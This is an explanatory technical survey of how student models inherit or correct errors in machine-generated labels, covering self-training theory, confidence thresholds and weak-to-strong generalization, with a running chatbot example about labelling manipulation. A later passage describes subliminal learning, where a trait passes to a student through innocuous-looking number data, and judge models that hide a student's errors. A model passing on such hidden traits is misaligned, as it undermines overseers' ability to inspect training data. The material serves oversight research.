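A larger $n$ shrinks the variance but doesn't change the average, so the vote becomes almost certain to be right if $p$ is below one half and almost certain to be wrong if $p$ is above it.

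| Similar replies in the vote | Wrong result, ordinary reply ($p$ = 5%) | Wrong result, warm, honest reply ($p$ = 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 84% |
| 11 | under 0.001% | 97% |
| 101 | practically 0% | practically 100% |

With a hundred times as much data, the student would only learn more precisely that 75% of warm, honest replies carry the label "manipulative".

Much of the research on learning from wrong labels assumes that errors are random or depend only on the true class. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, point out that machine labels don't fit this assumption. The labeler computes each label from the example's content, so the chance of an error depends on the content too. Optimistic results about random noise therefore don't apply to machine labels without an argument that the labeler's errors are spread out across examples.

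They also showed the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 25 human labels per class and machine labels for the rest, accuracy rose for classes that the model already handled well, such as cars, but stayed low for dogs. When half of the classes had only 12 human labels each, accuracy on dogs fell. They attribute this to the training method, which teaches the model to give altered copies of an image the same label. If the machine label is wrong, the model learns to give all the copies the wrong label.

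*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) found the same split in *distillation*, where a student model trains on another model's predicted probabilities, here mixed with the original human labels. The study compared each student with an identical model trained on the human labels alone.

| Data | Change in average accuracy (points) | Change for the hardest groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
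| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | +0.4 | −2.6 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | +1.9 | +3.3 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100 with many rare classes | +2.2 | −1.5 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-10 with many rare classes | +1.9 | +4.4 (worst class) |
| Adult (census records) | +3.1 | −5.9 (Asian men), −2.4 (Black women) |

The average rose in all five rows, but the hardest groups did worse in three. Rarity alone doesn't explain these declines, since a rare class can still be easy to learn, and the worst class in the uneven version of CIFAR-10 improved.

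These figures compare the student with a model trained on human labels, not with the labeler, so they aren't amplification factors. For the uneven version of CIFAR-100, Lukasik and colleagues also compared the student with its labeler, sorting the classes into ten groups by the labeler's accuracy. In five groups, the labeler on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and in those groups the student was generally less accurate than the labeler. This is the closest measured parallel to the warm, honest replies.

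### How neighbouring examples correct a label

The majority calculation takes the kinds of reply as given. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, did without that assumption and proved a limit on the student's error that depends on which examples lie close to which. It needs three definitions:

- **Neighbourhood.** Choose some small alterations that should leave the label unchanged, such as cropping a photograph or rewording a reply. Two examples are neighbours if some altered version of one coincides, or nearly does, with an altered version of the other. The neighbourhood $\mathcal N(V)$ of a set $V$ contains all the neighbours of its members, and the members themselves.
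- **Expansion factor, $c$.** Any small set of examples from one class must have a neighbourhood at least $c$ times as large as itself, or one that covers the whole class. If $P_i$ measures shares of class $i$, this means $P_i(\mathcal N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$.
- **Boundary share, $\mu$.** This is an upper limit on the share of examples whose true label changes under one of the permitted alterations.

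The student has to do more than fit the machine labels. Its training must also penalise it for giving different labels to an example and to altered versions of that example. If it finds the best balance of these two aims, then

$$\text{student's error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\times\text{labeler's error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

The theorem requires that the labeler be wrong on less than one third of every class, and that sets up to the size of its worst class error expand by a factor above 3. The $c$ in the formula is the smaller of that expansion factor and 1 divided by the labeler's error rate in its worst class. At $c = 3$ the first multiplier is 1, so the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

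If a labeler is wrong on 10% of examples and $c = 6$, the student's error is at most $\frac{2}{5}\times 10\% + \frac{12}{5}\mu$, or 4% plus $2.4\mu$, provided that sixfold expansion holds and no class has more than one sixth of its labels wrong. If rewording never changed the true label ($\mu = 0$), the amplification factor would be at most 0.4. If it changed the label for 2.5% of examples, the limit would be 10%, the same as the labeler's error, so improvement would no longer be guaranteed. This could easily happen when the labels are for manipulation, since adding "nobody else will understand you" to a kind message may be enough to change its true label.

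The proof is easiest to follow when $\mu$ is zero and the student is perfectly consistent. Let $E$ be the labeler's error rate.

1. Let $V$ be the examples that both the labeler and the student get wrong, and $P(V)$ their share of the data.
2. The student labels neighbours alike, so it also gives the wrong label to all of $V$'s neighbours in the same true class.
3. Those neighbours make up at least $c\,P(V)$ of the data. The labeler got at most $E$ of the data wrong, so at least $c\,P(V) - E$ of the data consists of neighbours with correct machine labels. The student disagrees with every one of those labels.
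4. If $P(V)$ is larger than $E/(c-1)$, then $c\,P(V) - E$ is larger than $P(V)$. The student's mistakes on $V$ spare it $P(V)$ of disagreement with the machine labels but cost it more than that among the neighbours, so its total disagreement exceeds $E$.
5. The true labelling is also consistent and disagrees with the machine labels on exactly $E$ of the data. A student with more disagreement than that is not the best fit, so $P(V)$ can be at most $E/(c-1)$.
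6. The same count limits the student's new mistakes, on examples that the labeler got right, to another $E/(c-1)$. Together they make $2E/(c-1)$.

A student can beat its labeler without any new labels because the choice of alterations adds information. Whoever chooses them decides which differences don't matter to the concept. A student trained only to match the machine labels could reproduce them perfectly, including every error.

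It is hard to check whether real data expand this way, because the condition concerns all possible examples, not just those in a training set. Wei and colleagues used an image generator as a stand-in for all possible images. When they searched everything it could produce, they found correctly classified images close to typical misclassified ones. Among 100,000 generated training images, the nearest correctly classified ones were much further away. This supports the assumption for photographs, but they did not run the test on text.

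### A misunderstanding with no correct neighbours

The chatbot's labeler could easily meet the one-third condition despite mislabeling 75% of warm, honest replies. If 50,000 of the replies are truly fine, its 5,500 errors among them give an average error rate of 11%.

The expansion condition fails in this case. Suppose that rewording a warm reply always produces another warm reply. The neighbourhood of the 4,000 warm, honest replies is then the same 4,000 replies, so the expansion factor is 1. Within this group, a consistent student that calls every reply manipulative disagrees with 1,000 machine labels, while one that calls every reply fine disagrees with 3,000, so the wrong answer fits the machine labels better.

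Wei and colleagues also proved a relaxed version, in which only sets of mistakes that make up more than a chosen share $q$ of the data need to have more correctly labelled neighbours than members. If a fully consistent student disagrees with the machine labels no more often than the labeler is wrong, its error is then at most $2q$. If the random slips have plenty of correct neighbours, the chatbot's data meet this condition with $q$ a little over 3%, which limits the student's error to about 6%, an improvement on 8%. But a student could get all 4,000 warm, honest replies wrong, and nothing else, and still be well within that limit.

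The theorem also suggests a repair, which is to enlarge the set of alterations so that neighbourhoods grow. If the company's rewording could turn a warm, honest reply into a cool, honest one, the isolated group would gain neighbours among the ordinary replies, where about 95% of labels are right. But someone has to realise that warmth is the problem, and the rewording must not add or remove manipulation, because either change would raise $\mu$.

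### How accurate the first labels must be

A stronger guarantee is possible for simpler data. In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) studied data that form two round clusters of equal size, one for each class. The labeler is a *linear classifier*, which computes a weighted sum of an example's features and assigns a class by whether the sum is positive or negative. It labels a small batch of new examples, adjusts its weights slightly to fit those labels, and labels the next batch with the adjusted weights.

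They proved that if the first labeler's error rate is below a certain constant, this process comes as close as desired to the best possible classifier. The number of unlabelled examples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best error rate grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. If the clusters are far enough apart, the number of human labels needed for the first labeler grows with $d$ but doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so getting closer to the best error rate takes only more unlabelled data.

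At each step, examples with correct labels pull the weights towards the best direction, and examples with wrong labels can pull them away. When few enough labels are wrong, the weights move towards the best direction overall, so the next labels are slightly better. By symmetry, a labeler that starts out wrong on nearly every example would end up close to the reverse of the best direction.

The constant is

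$$C_{\text{err}} = \frac{R^2}{72\,C_\ell\,U'}$$

where $R$ and $U'$ describe how densely the data fill the middle of a cluster and $C_\ell$ depends on the training loss. For clusters with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, this comes to at most about 0.16%, or one wrong label in 600. Few labelers of value concepts are anywhere near that accurate. But Frei and colleagues proved only that an error rate below the constant is enough. They didn't prove that a higher one leads to failure, and the real tipping point may be far more forgiving.

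The bigger obstacle to applying the result is that its data form two round clusters, with no third group, such as the warm, honest replies, that belongs to one class but looks like the other.

### Why the data need a gap

*Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) shows another reason the clusters matter. It also studies linear classifiers, but lets the distance between the classes vary from example to example. If this distance is always above some minimum, a *margin* separates the classes, meaning a gap that is empty apart from random noise. Retraining on machine labels can then bring a very large improvement, provided the first classifier points closely enough in the right direction.

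They found a case without a margin in which training on machine labels corrects none of the labeler's mistakes. The examples' distances from the class boundary came from a distribution that starts at zero, so the two classes formed a single cloud. The student minimised its squared error on unlimited machine-labelled data, and its weights were an exact positive multiple of the labeler's. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no labels, so the student agreed with the labeler on every example, an amplification factor of exactly 1. A single cloud has no gap to show where one class ends and the other begins, so the student learns the boundary the labeler drew. Keeping only the labeler's most confident labels made no difference.

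The result depends on how the student trains. When Oymak and Gulcu penalized large weights or stopped training after one step, the student did improve on the labeler. For example, with a noise variance of 1, stopping early reduces an error of 45 degrees in the classifier's direction to about 27 degrees. Both techniques push the weights towards the direction in which the data vary most, which in this model is the direction that separates the classes.

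Chatbot replies might vary most in warmth or length. Oymak and Gulcu give a similar example, in which the true classes separate along one axis but the widest gap in the data lies along another. Self-training without human labels would find the wider gap. For a value concept, there may be no gap in the right place, because ordinary persuasion shades into manipulation. In that case, self-training can't learn from unlabelled replies where the company's staff would separate the two.

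### Confirmation bias

In many systems the same network is both labeler and student, labelling new data as it trains and learning from those labels. A wrong label then makes the network more likely to repeat the mistake, a problem called *confirmation bias*. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that simple training on machine labels makes a network overfit to the wrong ones.

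Two changes to the training reduced the problem. *Mixup* blends pairs of examples and their labels, so the network can't fit any single label too closely. Requiring a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every batch keeps correcting the network towards the human labels. Another remedy gives the network two outputs. One trains only on human labels and produces the machine labels, while the other learns from the machine labels, so errors in the machine labels don't feed straight back into the labelling. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) tested this method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in their survey *Self-Training*. It raised accuracy on both, more so on CIFAR-100, and the gain shrank as the number of human labels grew.

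This is consistent with *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), which found that confirmation bias is worse with fewer human labels. The accuracy of the earliest machine labels matters most, because much of the overfitting seems to happen early in training.

Fresh data can help as well. In simulations by Oymak and Gulcu, three passes that each used new unlabelled examples worked noticeably better than twenty over the same ones, where the classifier could settle into a poor solution that kept reproducing itself. New data change which random slips occur, so the slips stop reinforcing one another. A labeler that confuses warmth with manipulation will confuse them in the new data too. (A later section follows errors through repeated rounds of labelling.)

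### Confidence thresholds

The usual defence against confirmation bias is to train only on labels to which the labeler assigns a high probability. The labeler gives each example a probability for each class, and the developer discards the example if the highest probability is below a threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95. The threshold can be fixed, or it can vary by class or adjust automatically during training.

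Discarding machine labels below a confidence threshold helps when the labeler tends to be more confident in its correct labels than in its wrong ones. Random mistakes often fall near the labeler's decision boundary, where its probabilities are close to 0.5, so a threshold removes many of them. *Freeze, Prompt, and Adapt* (2025) tested several thresholds on network-structured data that differed from the labeler's training data, and higher thresholds consistently gave more accurate machine labels.

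A high threshold makes the kept labels more accurate but leaves fewer examples, so it doesn't guarantee a better student. Amini and colleagues compared thresholds on nine datasets, each with 99 to 1,094 human labels. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the student did worse on all nine than a model trained on the human labels alone. At 0.9, it did better on only two. A method that set the threshold automatically, by weighing the estimated error of the kept labels against their number, matched or beat the human-labels-only model on all nine. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the human labels alone gave 79.8% accuracy, the three fixed thresholds gave 66.5%, 70.5% and 82.3%, and the automatic one gave 85.7%.

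Very high thresholds carry a further risk, as Amini and colleagues note, because they rely heavily on a confidence measure that a small seed may have biased. Suppose the chatbot's labeler marks warm replies as manipulative with high confidence. The 1,000 warm, honest replies that it correctly marks as fine are the least warm ones, close to its decision boundary, so most of their labels have low confidence. A threshold might then discard 800 of these correct labels and keep all 3,000 wrong ones. Among the other replies, suppose it discards 4,000 of the 5,000 slips and 11,000 correct labels.

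| Kind of reply | Labels before | Wrong before | Labels kept | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm but honest | 4,000 | 75% | 3,200 | 94% |
| All others | 96,000 | about 5% | 81,000 | 1.2% |
| Total | 100,000 | 8% | 84,200 | 4.8% |

The threshold makes the labels more accurate overall, but it removes most of the correct labels for warm, honest replies. Almost all the remaining labels for those replies are wrong, so the student has few correct examples to learn from. The labeler that Lukasik and colleagues examined had the same weakness, since it was often confidently wrong in half of its groups of classes.

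One way to choose labels more carefully is to set a separate confidence threshold for each class, as *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) does when labelling image regions. It lowers the threshold for classes the model has learned poorly and raises it for classes the model predicts more often than the human labels would suggest. Together, the two adjustments raised recall on rare classes (the share of true cases found) to 86%, compared with about 77% for either one alone. The chatbot company could use the second adjustment, because its labeler produces 3,000 too many "manipulative" labels. But a higher threshold for "manipulative" would remove doubtful labels, whether right or wrong, before it removed the confident mistakes about warmth.

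*Approximately Bayes-Optimal Pseudo Label Selection* (Rodemann, Goschenhofer and colleagues, 2023) changed how confidence is measured. Its method averages over all the versions of the model that are plausible given the seed and selects labels that fit well across them, because a single fitted model may be overconfident. It did better than the usual selection rules on data with many features, where overfitting is likely. The method should help when a small seed fits several explanations and the fitted model happens to match a bad one. It can't help much if warmth and manipulation occur together throughout the seed, because most of the plausible versions will then confuse the two.

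Another approach tries to recover the uncertain examples near the decision boundary that thresholds discard. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), learning to correct these examples' labels didn't improve the student by itself, and sometimes made it worse. The best results came from first selecting the examples most useful for training and then correcting their labels.

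A developer can check whether confidence is reliable for a particular kind of example. A labeler can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about 4% of the data. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, therefore separates two conditions. If $G$ is the true label (1 for manipulative, 0 for fine), $p$ the labeler's score and $X$ some other known features of the example, they are

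$$\mathbb E[G \mid p] = p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E[G \mid p, X] = p$$

The common methods for correcting scores address only the first condition. The second requires the score to be right within each kind of example. Kurbucz studied statistical estimates that use machine labels, such as how much longer users stay after a manipulative reply, rather than a student's accuracy. Using a threshold to turn probabilities into hard labels biased those estimates even when both conditions held, while using the original probabilities didn't.

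The proposed check would also work for the chatbot. The company would use the replies that people have labelled to test whether warmth helps predict the human label once the labeler's score is known. If it does, the labeler's confidence means something different for warm replies, and a single threshold will be wrong for them. But the seed has only about 20 warm, honest replies, so the result would be very uncertain.

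## Which of the labeler's mistakes does a stronger student inherit?

The calculations so far are for a student that learns about manipulation only from the machine labels. But the student is usually a large language model that has already trained on a vast amount of text, including novels and advice columns in which people manipulate one another, and it is often more capable than the labeler. Training on the labels may then do more to pick out a concept the student already represents than to teach it a new one.

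When a stronger model trains on a weaker model's labels and ends up more accurate than the weaker one, researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalization*. The term comes from work at OpenAI by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their concern was that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The small model learned a task from true labels and then labelled new examples, on which a large model trained. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

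$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{labeler's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{labeler's accuracy}}$$

If the labeler's error rate is $E$ and the ceiling model's is $E_c$, the amplification factor is $1 - \text{PGR}\,(1 - E_c/E)$. With $E$ = 40% and $E_c$ = 20%, recovering half the gap (PGR = 0.5) gives a factor of 0.75, and recovering a tenth (PGR = 0.1) gives 0.95.

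| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak labelers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest labelers, over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The students beat their labelers almost everywhere, but by very little on human preferences, the task most like labelling a value concept.

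The students also copied some of their labelers' mistakes. On all three tasks, students agreed with their labelers more often than the labelers were right. If a labeler is right on 70 examples in 100 and the student agrees with it on 85, at least 15 of those agreements are on wrong labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting another model's errors, at least when it trains on limited data.

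Longer training weakened this protection. When the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on preferences and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires true labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same sequence in a mathematical analysis of small image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected labels early in training, but further training could then make it worse.

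### Mistakes the student can't fit

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that a student corrects its labeler's mistakes when it can't fit them without making errors elsewhere.

They tested this on film reviews with a very crude labeler. It marks a review as favourable if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", unfavourable if the reverse is true, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A favourable review that mentions a horrible villain and never uses "incredible" therefore gets the wrong label.

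A student that only counts words can match this labeler exactly by giving weight to only those two words. Its amplification factor is then 1, and it can only guess when a review contains neither word. The student in the experiment was a simple classifier that used SentenceBERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The review with the horrible villain gets numbers close to those of other favourable reviews. To reproduce its wrong label, the classifier would also have to classify many of those reviews as unfavourable, contradicting their correct labels.

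The theorem puts this into numbers, separately for each true class. Let $\alpha$ be the share of labels in the class that are wrong, and $d$ the share of the class on which the student disagrees with the labels. If the student always gives a review and its paraphrases the same label, then

$$\text{student's error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

The number $c$ measures how well paraphrasing connects correctly labelled reviews to wrongly labelled ones. If the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews, paraphrases of that 90% must reach a fraction greater than $0.9c$ of the wrongly labelled ones, and a consistent student is then right on those too. With $c = 0$, the formula limits the student's error to $d + \alpha$, because the student can be wrong only where it disagrees with a label or the label is wrong. An improvement is certain when $d$ is below $1.5c\alpha$.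 The theorem also requires that fewer than half the labels in the class be wrong and that the student fit the labels reasonably well.

This condition, unlike the expansion condition of Wei and colleagues, applies only to sets of examples that could result from the student being right or wrong, so researchers can estimate $c$ from a finite sample. Lang and colleagues estimated it by generating paraphrases of the reviews. The limits below come from a tighter version of the theorem. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

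| True class | Labeler's error | $c$ | Disagreement with labels | Predicted limit | Student's error | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Favourable | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1.06 |

The theory correctly predicted an improvement for unfavourable reviews but did not predict one for favourable reviews. The student did not closely copy the labels on favourable reviews, despite the factor of 1.06. If the worst disagreement and the worst error came from the same run, the student corrected about 13.5 of the 33 wrong labels in every 100 favourable reviews and made about 15.5 new mistakes on correctly labelled ones.

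The student also learned something about reviews that had no label, with worst error rates of 16% on unfavourable reviews and 29% on favourable ones. These results come from one dataset and one crude labeler, and the search for the worst value of $c$ was a heuristic that could have missed lower values.

For the chatbot company, whether the student inherits the labeler's mistake depends on how it represents warm, honest replies. If it represents a condolence much like other honest replies, it can't easily label the condolence manipulative without mislabeling the others too. If it represents warmth as a separate feature, it can label every warm reply manipulative without changing its labels for the rest.

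### The part of an error that a student can represent

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula for this with a simpler kind of student. Each label is a number, such as a degree of manipulation, and *risk* is the average squared difference between a prediction and the target. The student can represent any weighted sum of a fixed set of features. Given unlimited machine labels, it learns the weighted sum closest to those labels.

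The labeler's error then splits into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student's features can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that they can't:

$$\text{labeler's risk} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

$$\text{student's risk} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + A$$

Here $A$ is the risk the student would still have after training on perfect labels, because its features can't represent the whole target. The student inherits all of $e_{\text{in}}$ and filters out all of $e_{\text{out}}$, so it beats its labeler only if $e_{\text{out}}$ is larger than $A$.

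In their example, two labelers each have a risk of 5, the sum of a large error (4) and a small error (1). The student's floor $A$ is 2.

| Where the large error lies | Labeler's risk | Student's risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the student's features | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.6 |
| Inside the student's features | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1.2 |

Choosing the most accurate labeler can therefore be a mistake. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a labeler's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. The chatbot labeler's random slips have little to do with any feature of the replies, so most of that error would fall outside what the student's features can represent. Its confusion about warmth falls within that range if "warm" is one of those features.

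In the formula, making the student more capable by adding features lowers $A$, but it also lets the student represent, and so inherit, more of the labeler's error. A student that could represent everything would have $A = 0$ and inherit all of the error, so the ratio would be exactly 1.

Other theoretical work on linear models also finds this filtering. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student inherits the labeler's precision on the concepts the labeler has learned and suppresses noise elsewhere. But concepts the labeler can't represent at all limit the student, because it has to discard information it could have learned from true labels. If the chatbot's labeler has no feature for exploiting a person's weakness, its labels could train the student to ignore that kind of manipulation.

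*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) reports a favourable case in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the labeler's, so cutting the labeler's error tenfold cuts the student's about a hundredfold. With other targets or stopping times, the student improved less on the labeler or not at all.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier theories gave the student more capacity than the labeler, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or an early stop to training. It studies a student that has none of these advantages and learns from a limited number of machine labels. In linear regression, $m$ labels confine the student's solution to $m$ dimensions, so the student may be unable to reproduce the labeler exactly. Most of these mechanisms work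 by making the labeler harder to copy, so training longer on many more machine labels could remove some of the protection against the labeler's mistakes.

### Two concepts behind the same labels

Unlabelled data can't be used to determine in advance which errors the student will filter out. Each machine label is the target plus the labeler's error, so adding an amount to the target and subtracting it from the error leaves every label the same.

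Li and Cai give an example with three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth +1 or −1. The labeler's output is $2u + z + v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$. The target is either $\tfrac12 u + v$ or its negative, $-\tfrac12 u - v$.

| Target | Labeler's risk | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12 u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| $-\tfrac12 u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

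Training a student makes results worse in the first case and better in the second, even though the examples, the machine labels and the student are identical in both. Any method that uses only these to predict whether training will help must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, no matter how much unlabelled data it has or how many students it trains.

The chatbot company is in the same position. One group of staff might count emotional warmth as manipulative, while another might not. The labeler's 100,000 labels and the student trained on them could be the same for both groups, but the groups would count different outputs as mistakes. Only further human judgments can show which group's concept is the target (a later section covers how to use them).

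This analysis assumes squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, such as a simple classifier on top of a frozen network. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model changes the features, so the split into inherited and filtered error no longer holds exactly. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic and don't show how often accuracy diverges from value to the student in practice. The ambiguity about the target doesn't depend on linearity, though, because any student that learns only from machine labels will be the same whichever concept the staff had in mind.

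### When rare cases are more common in the pool

If a company suspects a problem with warm replies, adding more of them to the unlabelled pool can backfire. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) shows how this happens in data with a shortcut feature. For example, if most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, the background usually identifies the animal, but a minority of examples break the pattern.

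Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the seed and $\eta_u$ its share of the pool. In this model, if the student and the labeler represent the irrelevant feature in unrelated ways, the shortcut adds an amount proportional to $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$ to the student's error. The student always improves on its labeler if the shares are equal and the pool is large enough, but if the shares differ, it may not improve even with unlimited machine labels. For example, with a minority of 40% in the seed and 10% in the pool, the student does worse than its labeler on balanced test data if the two groups are different enough.

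Experiments on four image collections fitted this. A larger minority share in the pool helped the student when the seed was balanced. But when the seed contained few or no minority examples, the student gained most from an equally lopsided pool, and the gain shrank as the pool became more balanced, probably because the labeler does worst on the added minority examples and mislabels many of them.

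To fix this, the researchers retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a label less heavily. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and raised accuracy on the worst group of one bird dataset by a relative 21%. When the seed was imbalanced and the pool was balanced, the method worked partly by dropping minority examples from the training set. In the researchers' model, the labeler could represent the right answer and went wrong only because its data was limited and noisy, which is an easier case than a labeler that has learned a different concept.

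### Predicting which labels are right

A developer can also try to remove wrong labels before a strong student fits them. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a labeler answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as labeler and a 70-billion one as student, the student's accuracy on a difficult test rose from 18.2% to 34.0%. Stricter filtering made the remaining labels more accurate, but past a certain point it made the student worse, because the remaining questions were too easy and covered fewer topics; the share of counting and probability questions, for example, fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Accuracy reached 35.2% when the trained student answered the discarded questions and the researchers added its consistent answers to the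 training set.

Agreement among a labeler's answers still only measures its confidence, and a labeler can be consistently wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each label is right. The network's input is the labeler's *hidden state*, the list of numbers the labeler computes internally at the last word of its answer. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the labeler's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

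| Task | Labeler → student | Labeler | Random selection | Trust selection | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

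The last four columns give each student's accuracy after training on the same number of examples. In general knowledge, the selected labels worked almost as well as true ones. The gain in mathematics was small. In chess, one student did better with the selected labels than with true ones, while another remained far below the accuracy it reached with true labels.

Two things help explain how imperfect labels could beat true ones. The network selected easier puzzles, which helped smaller students but not the largest. It also kept some moves that the puzzle collection counted as wrong but a chess engine rated higher than the official answer. Replacing the 4.7% of labels that differed from the official answers lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles.

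The method needs labelled examples in the same format as the new task, though they can come from a different dataset. A network trained on multiple-choice questions did worse on chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also warn that selection based on the labeler's internal state could amplify biases in that state.

All three tasks have checkable answers. When a labeler lacks a fact, its hidden state may differ from the one behind a correct answer, and the network could detect that difference. If a labeler has learned that warmth is manipulation, its hidden state for a condolence may look just like its state for real manipulation. The network could still learn to distrust "manipulative" labels on warm replies, but only from human labels that show the mistake, and the company's seed has few of those.

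### Labelers and students from the same family

A student can correct its labeler more easily if the two have different weaknesses. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ask how a student with 60% accuracy could train on a labeler with 70% and reach 75%. They explain this by complementary knowledge, which means each model is right on some questions the other gets wrong. They measured the similarity of 12 labeler-student pairs before training on 15 language tasks, and the gains depended on both accuracy and how well the two models complemented each other. A labeler and student from the same developer may misread "manipulative" in the same way, in which case the student's earlier training would not correct the mistake.

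Related models can also pass on traits that don't appear in the data. In experiments on *subliminal learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The researchers did not see this effect when the two models had different base models. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in an open Qwen model, and a second team reproduced it in one of Google's Gemma models.

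The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If that's right, the risk depends on how a developer trains the student as well as on which model generated the data. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models. So far, the experiments show that reading the training examples isn't always enough to predict what a student will learn from them.

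*Preference leakage* is a related measurement problem, in which a judge model favours a student because the student learned from that judge or a closely related model. Suppose the chatbot company's student wrongly marks 3,600 of the 4,000 warm, honest replies as manipulative, and the company checks it with a judge that, like the labeler, wrongly marks such replies as manipulative. If the judge marks all 4,000 that way, it will count the student's 3,600 mistakes as correct and its 400 correct answers as mistakes. The company would measure a 10% error rate on these replies when the true rate is 90%.

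### A misunderstanding that is easy to learn

A very capable student could easily learn either the staff's rule, "manipulative", or the labeler's mistaken rule, "manipulative or warm". The two rules differ only on the warm, honest replies, and most of the machine labels on those replies fit the mistaken rule. Training the student to match the labels therefore favours the mistaken rule, and greater ability doesn't change that.

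Early in training, the student may still apply the idea of manipulation it learned from ordinary text. If that idea matches the staff's, the student makes no mistakes on warm, honest replies, and its amplification factor for them is 0. With more training, it can shift to the rule that fits the labels better and misjudge all of those replies. This would resemble the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw on the preference task, though their results don't establish that simple misunderstandings caused the pattern.

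Burns and colleagues found that larger students copy fewer of their labelers' errors, which is some reason for optimism. But the labelers in those experiments were small models that were bad at a task, and many of their mistakes may have been irregular and hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues warned that a strong student could learn to imitate systematic errors that are easy to learn. In their first tests with different kinds of error, students improved more on their labelers when the errors were harder to imitate.

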